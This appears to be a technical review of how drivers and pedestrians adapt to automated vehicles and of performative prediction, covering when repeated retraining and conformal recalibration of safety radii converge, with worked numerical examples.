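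Even with perfect measurements, the study could not show that drivers had learned anything, because it compares two kinds of target rather than two points in time. Drivers may have treated a car with sensors on its roof this way the first time they saw one. Showing learning would require data from the same streets as people got used to the cars, or from before and after a software change. Alhuraish and colleagues also concede that the longer gap the Waymo car leaves ahead may itself have made room for these cut-ins.

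### Exploitation or a better estimate of risk

Besides exploitation, Alhuraish and colleagues offer a second explanation, which they call implicit recalibration. Drivers may have noticed that the automated car brakes smoothly and reliably, and concluded, correctly, that a small gap in front of it is less risky than the same gap in front of a human driver. They argue that engineers face closer cut-ins under either explanation.

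That is true only while the controller stays the same. Exploitation relies on the car giving way, whereas recalibration is a response to how well it can brake. If a company makes its cars yield less readily without changing the braking, drivers who were exploiting them should back off, but drivers who had revised their estimate of the risk would have less reason to. That estimate can also be wrong in conditions the drivers haven't seen, such as an icy road.

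Chung and colleagues provide some evidence that lane changes are not usually a game of chicken, in which the best reply to a driver who yields is to push ahead. They classified drivers as cooperative or uncooperative by how they moved, then inferred from those choices how much each side valued the possible outcomes. They looked for social dilemmas, in which cooperating makes traffic safer but leaves the cooperative driver open to exploitation. The driver changing lanes faced a dilemma in about 4% of cases, and the driver behind in about 11%. Chicken was rare, and most of the dilemmas were either prisoner's dilemmas, in which pushing ahead is the better choice whatever the other driver does, or stag hunts, in which the best reply to a cooperative driver is to cooperate.

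In simulations of repeated encounters with these payoffs, cooperation grew regardless of the share of automated cars. If that happened on real roads, a cautious car would make its neighbors more careful. However, the growth was only simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that their labels for the two groups are open to interpretation. Two cars in a lane change are also more evenly matched than a car and a pedestrian at a crossing.

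### Changing the label and changing the motion

In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment that changed what drivers believed about a car without changing how it moved. Eighteen men drove their own cars on a quiet Dutch road, where they met a Toyota Prius nine times after a practice run. The same professional drove the Prius every time, at the same speeds. In six of the nine runs, the Prius had a fake laser sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker, and its driver kept his hands low on the wheel.

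In one part of the test, each participant sat in a parked car and lowered a hand at the last moment when they would still have pulled out in front of the Prius, which approached at 40 km/h. The time left before the Prius arrived, called the critical gap, measures stated intent, since nobody actually pulled out. The gap was significantly smaller when the Prius looked automated. Before the last three of these runs, some participants read that the Prius drove very safely and predicted other road users accurately. Their mean critical gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds, a difference of about 14 m at that speed. Among participants who read that the Prius sometimes failed to detect its surroundings, the mean hardly changed, from 6.72 to 6.54 seconds.

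In the overtaking part, which measured real maneuvers, participants who had read the favorable text returned to the lane 1.3 seconds ahead of the Prius, compared with 1.7 seconds in runs without any text. When participants followed the Prius, its label did not significantly affect the distance they kept. Soni and colleagues suggest that people take more risk when the automated car is behind them because they expect it to keep a safe distance. This fits exploitation and recalibration equally well.

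The experiment also provides slight evidence of learning. Participants who had to slow down behind the Prius before overtaking it tended to move back in closer with each further encounter (a correlation of −0.51). Those who overtook without slowing down showed no such trend. The favorable text always came late in the sequence, so it may partly explain why the first group moved in closer.

In *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* (2019), Rahmati, Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues tested whether the way a car moves affects how people follow it. Participants in Texas drove the last car in a line of three. The middle car moved either like a human-driven car or like an automated one, whose motion was mostly smoother. Participants followed the two significantly differently, and the researchers concluded that drivers felt more comfortable behind the automated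 car. In Texas A&M Engineering's *Transportation Research Board recognizes graduate students for contribution to field* (2019), Rahmati said that people also drove closer to it and put less weight on the risk of a crash.

A later analysis of the same data does not support the claim about distance. Zhang and Talebpour (2023), in *Characterizing Human–Automated Vehicle Interactions*, fitted a standard car-following model to 85 runs by nine drivers, who did not know which kind of car was ahead. Drivers aimed for a time gap of 1.52 seconds behind the human-style car and 1.53 seconds behind the automated one. However, the random part of their acceleration fell from 0.38 to 0.11 m/s² when they followed the automated car. Since the drivers didn't know what they were following, the likely cause is the smoother motion of the car ahead. This would help a predictive controller, because steadier drivers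 are easier to forecast.

Alhuraish and colleagues describe both experiments differently. They say Soni and colleagues found shorter following distances and Rahmati and colleagues found more variable speeds. An engineer who relied on those summaries would prepare for the wrong kind of adaptation.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*, tested ten drivers in 14 runs each, with the automated car recognizable in only some runs. According to Chung and colleagues, drivers behaved differently only when they could recognize it. Soni and colleagues add that drivers who trusted automated cars followed more closely, skeptics stayed farther back, and neutral drivers did not change their distance. An average over all drivers could therefore show no adaptation even if many individuals adapted in opposite directions.

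Recordings of ordinary traffic cover many more drivers than experiments do, but give researchers less control over driving conditions. In *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behaviour of Human Drivers*, Zhang, Masoud and Masoud used a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft with over 1,000 hours of automated driving, and found that people kept shorter and less variable time gaps behind automated cars than behind human-driven ones. In *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, Wen, Jian and He (2023) used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers drivers' preferences from their behavior. Chung and colleagues report that the preferences inferred from Waymo recordings differed between people following automated cars and people following human-driven ones.

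Lu, Tan and Zhang, in *Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior*, also used Waymo data and found that people drove more steadily behind the automated car but no more safely. They attribute the steadiness mainly to the automated car's smaller changes in speed. Together, these studies provide stronger evidence that people drive more steadily behind automated cars than that they follow them more closely.

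### Waymo becomes more assertive

By late 2025, Waymo had made its cars less cautious. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, as saying that it had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Ludwick said that the company needed the change to expand in San Francisco, where the streets get very busy, and that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Bindley compares the cars to a nice guy tired of "being taken advantage of", but Ludwick did not say that other drivers were exploiting them. The reasons Ludwick gave are closer to the freezing robot problem than to exploitation.

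A safety guarantee based on data from before the change relies on responses to a different controller. Some people noticed the change quickly. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo car had started accelerating as soon as he was past its front, and that he concluded the company had made the programming more aggressive. If many people draw the same conclusion, they may step out less readily. Waymo's researchers published the dataset behind the cut-in study in 2021, so the gaps in that study come from the earlier, more hesitant cars. Comparing them with gaps from 2026 would help separate exploitation from recalibration.

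### Why the crash rate can be low anyway

Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, even if people take more risks around them. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, covers crashes from 2021 to 2024 in four cities. Per mile, the driverless cars were in 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, and in 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

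Companies have to report scrapes that most people would never report to the police, so for the comparison the IIHS researchers kept only crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, it was 4% higher.

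This record is compatible with adaptation, and in Millard-Ball's model it would help cause adaptation, since people step out because the car so rarely fails to stop. A crash rate depends on both how often people create dangerous situations and how often the car fails to resolve them. Suppose drivers cut in front of automated cars twice as often as in front of human-driven ones, but each cut-in is one-fifth as likely to end in a crash. The automated cars would then have 60% fewer crashes from cut-ins, compared with 80% fewer if drivers hadn't adapted. In the cut-in study, the Waymo car slowed by a median of 2.42 km/h in the two seconds after a cut-in, against 1.42 km/h for human-driven vehicles, so it may have offset some of the risk that other drivers created.

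The human drivers in the IIHS comparison also include people who were drunk, tired or distracted. An automated car can avoid those failures and still lose some of its advantage when people exploit its caution. Crashes involving only one vehicle were 85% rarer for Waymo, so the reduction in crashes involving other vehicles must have been smaller than the overall 68%. Adaptation could explain part of that difference, but so could the fact that no car can prevent every crash another driver causes.

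Crash counts are also too coarse to detect moderate adaptation. With 64 crashes, chance could move the total up or down by about a quarter, so a 10% increase caused by bolder drivers would be indistinguishable from chance. Crash counts also reflect everything that protects the car, including emergency braking and the other driver's reactions. Coverage could fall well below its target for years before crash statistics showed a difference.

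## Testing whether repeated retraining settles

When forecasts go out of date, a company usually collects new data and retrains its forecaster. If people respond to the retrained version, the new data go out of date too. Each round may bring the forecasts closer to what people do, or people may keep changing their behavior so that the forecasts never match it. Engineers can estimate which will happen from how strongly people respond and from the first few retrained models.

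### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* treats retraining as a loop. A company deploys a model θ and collects data from D(θ), the behavior that θ brings about. It then finds the model with the lowest average loss on those data, deploys it, and starts again. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong model θ is about a data point z.

Retraining leaves a performatively stable model unchanged, because no other model fits the behavior it causes any better. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the behavior it causes. Finding an optimal model requires evaluating each candidate on different data, whereas the search for a stable model compares candidates on the same data.

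The paper illustrates the difference with biased coins. Each coin carries a mark X, either +1 or −1, and lands heads with probability 0.5 + μX + εθX. The model forecasts this probability as 0.5 + θX, and the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails). Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. Before anyone publishes a forecast, coins marked +1 land heads 70% of the time, so the first model has θ = 0.20. Publishing that forecast raises the rate to 74%. Repeated retraining then gives θ = 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, approaching 0.25.

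| Model | θ | Forecast for coins marked +1 | Actual rate of heads | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model has the lowest loss even though its forecast is too high, because a higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Retraining can't reach the optimal model, because on the data that the stable model produces, the optimal model's loss would be 0.194, which is worse than the stable model's. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, also called *Performative Prediction*, uses "learning" to mean fitting current data better and "steering" to mean moving the data to where prediction is easier.

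*Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. To check stability, engineers can deploy a model, collect data, retrain, and see whether the new model does noticeably better on those data. To check optimality, they would also need to know how every other model would perform on the behavior it would cause.

### When retraining converges

The main theorem of the original paper has three conditions:

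- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the model's parameters. It curves upward like a bowl, so a model at distance m from the best one has a loss at least γm²/2 higher.
- The loss is β-smooth. Moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at most β.
- The distribution map is ε-sensitive. Changing the model by one unit shifts behavior by at most ε in Wasserstein distance.

If εβ/γ is below 1, exactly one model is stable, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

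The proof compares two deployed models, θ and φ. The behaviors they cause differ by at most ε times the distance between them, so the slope of the average loss, measured at any one model, differs by at most εβ times that distance. Let G(θ) and G(φ) be the models that retraining produces from the two sets of data. At G(φ), the slope on φ's data is zero, so the slope on θ's data is at most εβ‖θ − φ‖. But on θ's data the lowest point of the bowl is G(θ), and strong convexity makes the slope at G(φ) at least γ times the distance from there. Therefore

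‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖.

Retraining brings any two models closer together when the ratio is below 1. Retraining doesn't change the stable model, so each round must bring any other model closer to it.

For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the ratio is 0.2, and each round cuts the distance to the stable model to a fifth, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. Three rounds remove more than 99% of the initial error. With a ratio of 0.9, removing 99% can take 44 rounds, which is 11 years for a company that releases new software every three months. So a loop that is certain to settle in theory can still be useless in practice, because streets and traffic will change for other reasons in the meantime.

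If any one of the conditions is missing, retraining can fail to settle. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is εθ, where ε is positive. For a fixed y, the loss is a straight line in θ, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. After the company deploys θ = 1, the outcome is positive and the best fit is −1. After it deploys −1, the outcome is negative and the best fit is 1. Because the loss has no curvature, the models alternate forever, however small ε is.

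A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that retraining will fail. The same paper used data on 18,357 people to simulate loan applicants who could change three of their ten recorded features to look more creditworthy. Retraining settled within a few rounds when sensitivity was low and diverged when it was high. Updating the model by one small step per round also settled at low sensitivities, although none of the sensitivities tested met the theoretical condition for that method.

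The first condition is the bigger obstacle for a safety controller, because the forecaster in the standard design is a neural network, and its loss isn't convex in its parameters. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the network, though it can cover a simple forecaster with a few coefficients.

### How far the stable model can be from the best one

With a strongly convex loss, every stable model lies within 2L_zε/γ of every optimal one, where L_z is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. In the coin example, limiting θ to at most 0.5 keeps forecasts between 0 and 1. L_z is then 1 and the bound is 0.2, while the actual distance is 0.08.

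The bound can also be too loose to exclude any model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the loss is −θz + θ²/2 and the outcome z is εθ. If ε is 0.75 and θ lies between −1 and 1, then β and γ are both 1, the ratio is 0.75, and each round of retraining shrinks θ by a quarter, toward zero. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero, so retraining settles on the worst model available. The bound guarantees only that the best model is within 1.5 of the stable one, which is true of every permitted model.

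In this example, the stable model is the worst one whenever the ratio is between 0.5 and 1. Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is bowl-shaped if the ratio is below 0.5 and a further condition on how behavior varies between models holds. Engineers could then approach the optimum by trying small changes and keeping those that help.

A stable model can be poor even when its forecasts are right on average. Suppose pedestrians watch how much a car slows, and the share who cross always equals the car's forecast. A forecast of 50% is then right on average, and retraining leaves it unchanged. Its squared loss is 0.25, the highest possible here, while a forecast of 0% or 100% would have no loss. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves more generally that forecasts can be stable and match average outcomes in every group anyone could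 check, yet explain none of the variation between people.

### A threshold that makes retraining alternate

The original paper's simplest example of failure uses a single forecast θ between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least 0.5 and 1 otherwise, and the loss is the squared error. For example, θ could be the forecast probability that a pedestrian at a certain corner steps into the street. If θ is at least 50%, the car sounds a warning and everyone waits; otherwise, the car stays silent and everyone steps out.

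Suppose the first model forecasts 0. The car gives no warning, people step out, and the retrained model forecasts 1. The car then warns everyone, nobody steps out, and the next model forecasts 0 again. No forecast is stable, so more data or more rounds can't make retraining settle. Each new model fits the previous data perfectly but wrongly predicts the behavior it causes. Its loss on that behavior is 1 in every round, while a constant forecast of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25, the lowest possible.

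Safety rules are prone to this problem because many of them are thresholds, such as "warn if the risk exceeds τ" or "brake if the gap is below d". Behavior can jump at a threshold. In this example it jumps when θ moves from 0.499 to 0.501, so no finite ε exists and the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

A braking threshold can fail in the opposite way. If the car brakes when it forecasts at least a 50% chance that someone will cross, and people cross only when it brakes, then forecasts of 0% and 100% are both stable. Retraining settles after one round, but the first model determines whether people at that corner end up always crossing or always waiting.

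Repeated retraining can settle when people respond gradually to the forecast. Suppose the car's warning gets louder as the forecast θ rises, and the share of people who step out is 0.9 − 0.8θ. Starting from a forecast of 0, retraining gives forecasts of 0.90, 0.18, 0.76, 0.30 and so on. They still swing between high and low, but each swing is 20% smaller than the last, so the forecasts settle at 0.5. If the share fell by more than one percentage point for each point added to the forecast, the swings would grow.

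### Estimating the feedback from three models

Engineers rarely know ε, β and γ in advance. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how to estimate the strength of the feedback from the retrained models. The method assumes that the average outcome is s + bf, where f is the deployed forecast, b is the strength of the feedback, and s stays the same whichever model is deployed. With a squared loss, retraining replaces the forecast f with s + bf, and repeated retraining settles if b is between −1 and 1. The analysis concerns the forecasts, not the parameters that produce them, so it can apply to a neural network flexible enough to fit any pattern in the data.

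Three successive models are enough to find b, which is the second change divided by the first. The first three coin models were 0.20, 0.24 and 0.248, so b = 0.008/0.04 = 0.2. The stable model is then (0.24 − 0.2 × 0.20)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25, and engineers can deploy it without waiting for retraining to reach it.

The formula assumes unlimited data. If sampling error moves each coin model by about 0.01, the error in the second change is about 0.014, which is larger than the change itself. The formula also assumes that nothing else is changing. Hardt shows that when s or b drifts over time, the ratio reflects both the drift and the feedback. People can also differ in how strongly they respond, so a single ratio for everyone can be below 1 even when b is above 1 for a small group. The forecasts for that group would then diverge, so engineers should compute b separately for groups that may respond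 differently, such as commuters and tourists.

If the feedback is too strong, a company can make retraining settle by adding a penalty δf² for large forecasts (regularization). Retraining then converges whenever b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. But the settled forecasts can be too low, which is dangerous in a safety controller. Suppose a car forecasts how far pedestrians will drift toward the road and gives them that much extra room. They drift 0.2 m plus 1.5 times the forecast. Without a penalty, the forecasts grow from 0.2 m to 0.5 m to 0.95 m and keep growing. With δ = 1, they settle at 0.4 m, but pedestrians then drift 0.8 m, twice as far as forecast. Someone who checked only whether the model had stopped changing would miss this error, but retraining once without the penalty would reveal it.

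### When finding a stable model is intractable

Once εβ/γ exceeds 1, switching from retraining to another method is unlikely to guarantee a stable model efficiently in the worst case. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete above that threshold. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class, so an efficient method for finding stable models would also find Nash equilibria efficiently. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

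The transition is sharp. Efficient methods exist for ratios very slightly above 1, but if engineers accept an error of 0.001 in the paper's measure of stability, hard cases already exist at a ratio of about 1.07, even with a squared loss and behavior that shifts linearly with the model. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove, without relying on unproved assumptions about computation, that in the worst case any method that learns by deploying a model and seeing what retraining returns needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

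Engineers tuning a single number don't face this difficulty. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon argued that a forecast between 0 and 1 always has a stable value if the outcome responds to it continuously, an argument presented in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey. At a forecast of 0 the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and at 1 it can't be higher, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range. Engineers can find this value by repeatedly halving the range. They deploy 0.5, then search the upper half if the outcome is higher and the lower half if it isn't, and after ten deployments they have the answer to within 0.001. This works even where ordinary retraining would swing ever more widely. It doesn't work if people's behavior jumps, as in the warning example, because then there may be no stable value.

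### Mixing past models

In the warning example, the forecasts settle if each retraining uses all the data collected so far instead of only the latest round. Each new forecast is then the average of all past outcomes. Starting from 0, the models are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on, approaching 0.5. No single stable model exists, but a random choice among the past models is very nearly stable. About half of the outcomes these models caused are 0 and half are 1, and no fixed forecast does better on those data than 0.5.

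Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that repeated retraining with a no-regret learner produces an approximately stable mixture of models however people respond, even if their responses jump suddenly. Regret is the total loss of the deployed models minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. A no-regret learner is a method whose regret per round shrinks toward zero whatever data arrive. If a company runs such a method for T rounds and picks one of the T models at random for each use, the mixture is stable up to an error of regret divided by T.

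The result needs no assumption about people because no-regret methods work against an adversary who sees each model before choosing the data, and people who respond to a deployed model have no more power than that adversary. The rest of the proof shows that randomness in individual observations averages out. The hardness result of Anagnostides and colleagues doesn't apply because the mixture doesn't have to be a single model.

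Gradient descent, which adjusts the model a little after every observation, can take many deployments. After T deployments, its error is at most 1.5GD/√T, where G is the steepest slope of the loss and D is the width of the range of models. If GD is 1, guaranteeing an error of 0.01 takes 22,500 deployments. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number to roughly d·log(1/error), where d is the number of parameters, so halving the error adds about d deployments instead of quadrupling the total. Each deployment shows the direction in which the loss falls on the data it caused, and this rules out a large share of the remaining models. The company then calculates how often to use each deployed model.

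For small errors, they also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. A forecaster with a million parameters could therefore need millions of deployments, but they estimate that a large social media platform might manage a few dozen a year. If εβ/γ is at most 1, the company can average the parameters of the models in this mixture to get a single stable model, so it doesn't have to keep randomizing.

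Both results need a convex loss in practice. The paper on deployments gives an example with a nonconvex loss where every mixture misses stability by at least 0.25. This guarantee therefore doesn't cover neural network forecasters either.

### What a stable mixture is worth for safety

A stable mixture of models has a low average loss compared with any single alternative, measured on the behavior the mixture caused. A safety guarantee has to limit how often people end up outside the predicted region, and the average loss can be low even if one model in the mixture fails often. Suppose a company randomizes over ten models. Pedestrians leave their predicted circles 1% of the time with nine of the models and 41% of the time with the tenth. The average is 5%, which meets a 95% coverage target. But if each car keeps the model it draws, the people who live near a car with the tenth model get only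 59% coverage.

The loss also usually differs from the failure rate. A miss counts as 1 and a hit as 0, so the number of misses isn't a convex function of the safety radius, and engineers have to train on a convex substitute such as squared error. A model can have a low squared error because it is very accurate for most pedestrians, yet miss a few by just enough to cause a collision.

A mixture can also be stable while people's behavior keeps changing. In the warning example, the forecasts approach 0.5 and the mixture becomes more and more stable by the definition, but the forecasts keep landing on either side of the threshold. Everyone at the corner therefore waits after one release and steps out after the next, forever.

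The comparison with alternatives is also limited because it holds the pedestrians' behavior fixed. No other model would have fitted that behavior better, but another model might have led the pedestrians to walk more safely. A mixture can be stable even if pedestrians routinely step out in front of the car.

Using a mixture on real streets is also harder than the theorem suggests, because the proof assumes that people respond to the particular model in use. As in a trial of two settings, pedestrians who can't tell the cars apart will respond to the mix, and may behave in ways the company didn't see when it deployed the models one at a time. Keeping the models in separate districts would help only if people there forget the models they encountered before.

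Farina and Perdomo extend their result to people who remember every past model, but the guarantee then covers only the sequence of models already deployed. On average, no single model would have done better on the behavior that occurred. The guarantee does not cover what happens if the company stops updating and picks randomly from the old models, because people with a different history may behave differently.

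## Recalibrating a controller while others respond to it

The convergence results for retraining do not cover neural network forecasters. A company can avoid this problem by keeping the forecaster fixed and recomputing only the safety radius, which is a single number or a short list of numbers. Each new radius can still change how people behave. Binny and Dixit repeat the calibration until the radius stops changing. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a control conference in June 2026, also widen each new radius in advance to cover how people might respond to it.

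### Deploy, measure, recompute, smooth

The procedure of Binny and Dixit starts with a controller that has no margin and repeats five steps:

1. Run the controller with its current radii, one for each step that it looks ahead.
2. Record K runs, including what the other agents do.
3. For each run and each look-ahead step, keep the largest forecast error at any moment of the run.
4. Apply the standard conformal formula to these K errors to get the recomputed radius q̂.
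5. Deploy the smoothed radius (1−γ)q + γq̂, where q is the current radius and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

With γ = 1, the controller adopts the recomputed radius at once. With γ = 0.5, it moves halfway there.

The procedure stops when the radius changes by less than a chosen tolerance. The paper gives two versions of this test, one comparing the recomputed radius with the current one and the other comparing two successive smoothed radii. The first is the better test, because smoothing alone can make successive radii differ by less than the tolerance. With γ = 0.2, a gap of 0.5 m between the recomputed and current radii changes the smoothed radius by only 0.1 m.

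The safety guarantee covers the final radius only if the procedure has converged, and it does not cover the radii the controller uses earlier.

### Why the direction of the response matters

Suppose that when a car uses a safety radius of q meters, a 90% guarantee needs a radius of 0.8 + s·q meters. A trial of two settings of q measures the slope s. The slope is positive if a wider margin makes people harder to predict, and negative if it makes them easier to predict, for example because they no longer have to dodge.

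With s = 0.5 and no smoothing, the radii are 0, 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5 m, and they settle at 1.6 m. Until they settle, each radius is too small for the behavior it causes. When the radius is 0.8 m, for instance, the other agents behave in a way that requires 1.2 m. If the engineers start at 3 m instead, the radii come down toward 1.6 m and each is wide enough.

With s = −1.2, recalibration leaves a radius of 0.364 m unchanged but moves nearby radii further from it. Starting at 0.40 m, the next radii are 0.32, 0.42, 0.30 and 0.44 m, with each swing 20% larger than the last. The swings grow until the radius alternates between 0 and 0.8 m, because it can't be negative. Smoothing fixes this by multiplying the difference from 0.364 m by 1 − γ(1 − s) each round. For γ = 0.5, this factor is −0.1, and starting from zero gives radii of 0.40, 0.36 and 0.364 m. For γ = 0.9, the factor is −0.98, so halving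 the difference takes about 34 rounds.

With s = 1.2, the radii are 0.8, 1.76, 2.91 and 4.29 m, and they grow without limit. The factor is now 1 + 0.2γ, which is above 1 for every positive γ, so smoothing only slows the growth. The needed radius always exceeds the deployed radius q by 0.8 + 0.2q meters, so no way of updating the radius can make it wide enough. The engineers would have to change how the car behaves near people instead.

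Enough smoothing can stabilize recalibration for any negative slope, but no amount can do so for a slope of 1 or more, even though slopes of −1.2 and 1.2 are equally strong responses. Engineers therefore need to know the sign of the response as well as its size. The sensitivities ε and L don't give the sign, because both measure distances between distributions.

### When recalibration converges

Binny and Dixit's convergence theorem depends only on how strongly the radius and the trajectories affect each other. It uses two Lipschitz constants, which limit how much an output can change per unit of change in the input. L_MPC limits how far everyone's trajectories shift, in Wasserstein distance, per unit of change in the radius. L_CP limits how far the recomputed radius moves per unit of shift in the trajectories. If the product of the two constants is below 1, each round brings any two starting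 radii closer together, as in the retraining theorem, and the procedure converges to a single stable radius. Smoothing preserves this, because each round then multiplies the distance between the two radii by at most 1 − γ plus γ times the product, which is also below 1.

They argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions. That is too optimistic for the Wasserstein distance, because it averages over all cases while a radius depends on a few large errors. Suppose that 90 of 100 errors are 0.5 m and the other ten are 2 m, so the 90th smallest is 0.5 m. If one more error grows from 0.5 m to 2 m, the average shift is 0.015 m, but the 90th smallest error grows by 1.5 m, a hundred times as much. Even when normally distributed errors only spread out, their 90th percentile moves about twice the Wasserstein distance.

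L_MPC can also be infinite. The theorem assumes that the planned path changes smoothly with the radius, but a planner may pass in front of a pedestrian at one radius and behind them at a slightly larger one. The two paths are far apart, and the pedestrian would probably respond to them very differently.

Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Performativity in Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems*, avoids the problem with L_CP by making the assumption directly about the quantile, the error size that sets the radius. The thesis concerns a machine whose disturbances depend on its own commands. The machine runs a fixed plan many times, and conformal prediction gives a radius for the disturbance at each time step. The engineers then compute the plan with the lowest worst-case cost within those radii, run the new plan, and repeat. In the ideal version, which has unlimited data, this converges if

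β√(ε₀² + ε₁² + …)/λ < 1,

where ε_t limits how far the radius at step t moves per unit of change in the plan, β measures how strongly disturbances change the slope of the cost, and λ is how sharply the cost curves upward as the plan moves away from the best one. Longer plans make the condition harder to meet. If every ε_t is 0.1, the square root is 0.5 for a plan of 25 steps and 1 for a plan of 100.

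With finite data, Zhang requires the ratio to be below one half. The proof also assumes that the worst disturbance points in the same direction whichever plan produced the radii, which Zhang concedes is not easy to satisfy. Under a weaker version of that assumption, the plans converge only to a neighborhood of a stable plan. The thesis contains no experiments, but it bounds the distance between the stable plan and the plan that is best when the disturbances each plan causes are counted. Binny and Dixit's convergence theorem does not bound that distance.

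### Two vehicles, then three

Binny and Dixit tested their procedure on simulated vehicles that had to cross a circle to goals roughly opposite their starting points. They compared calibrating once on 1,000 runs with calibrating in four rounds of 250 runs each. In another version, the vehicle also retrained its forecaster in every round. A run counted as successful if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and no collision occurred.

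| Vehicles and allowed misses | Method | Misses | Collisions | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, 15% | No margin | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| | One calibration | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| | Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| | Repeated, with retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three, 10% | No margin | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| | One calibration | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| | Repeated calibration | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
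| | Repeated, with retraining | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, only one of them used a margin, and a single calibration made that margin far too wide. It missed 0.3% of the time when 15% was allowed, probably because the calibration data came from vehicles dodging each other at close range. Once one vehicle kept its distance, the other strayed less from its intended path (0.08 units on average instead of 0.12) and became easier to predict, which is a negative response. None of these runs ended in a collision. The 9.5% that failed all took too long, and some of them deadlocked.

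Repeated calibration overshot before it settled, as the linear model predicts for a negative slope. The first recomputed radius missed 0.2% of the time and the second 16.6%, which was over the limit. The third and fourth missed 12.3% and 12.4%. Collisions rose from none in the first of these rounds to 6.5% in the second, then fell to 2.5% and 0.5%. These collisions were simulated, but on a street a second round like this would be a software release that hit people.

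The final versions were better at getting through than at avoiding collisions. In 200 test runs, single calibration had no collisions, repeated calibration had one, and the version with retraining had three. These counts are too small to rank the methods on safety.

With three vehicles, all of which used margins, a single calibration failed in the opposite direction and missed 40.4% of the time. Each vehicle made wide detours around the others, and a forecaster trained on more direct paths predicted those detours badly. Repeated calibration reduced the misses to 11.0%, still slightly above the limit. It didn't raise the success rate, and successful runs took 13.3 seconds instead of 11.0. The version that also retrained the forecaster had fewer misses and a higher success rate than either of these, and its successful runs took 11.9 seconds. Its earlier rounds missed 71%, 27% and 12% of the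 time, so only the last round stayed within the limit.

The three-vehicle results also show that a stopping test can pass too early. The radii met the test after about four rounds, but they began to swing again when Binny and Dixit let the version without retraining continue. The swings were larger with less smoothing. They concluded that the stable point was unstable, meaning a small disturbance pushes the radii away from it. In the linear model, growing swings that smoothing reduces are a sign of a slope below −1. But these vehicles had become harder to predict when margins first appeared, which suggests a positive slope, so no single slope describes them. The three vehicles were also recalibrating at once, each to the others' latest margins. Engineers can guard against a false stop by running several more rounds after the test passes.

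### Making every round safe

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues start with a radius that they assume to be safe, such as 2 m, and try to reduce it without ever deploying one that is too small. A simple example of a negative response shows why ordinary recalibration can't do this. Suppose a car using a radius of q meters needs a radius of 0.8 − 0.5q meters, and it starts at 1.2 m. Based on the errors recorded at 1.2 m, a radius of only 0.2 m would be enough. But when the car uses 0.2 m, the pedestrian becomes less predictable, and the car needs 0.7 m.

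Their method therefore adds an allowance for the response. Let r be the current radius, q the radius that the latest data call for, and r′ the next radius to deploy. If the car's commands change by at most Δu at any moment, the pedestrian's position changes by at most β_T·Δu over the T steps of the plan. The constant β_T is a sensitivity, since it limits how far a pedestrian moves in response to a change in the car's plan. No forecast error can grow by more than the pedestrian's position changes, so the next radius is wide enough if

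r′ ≥ q + β_T·Δu.

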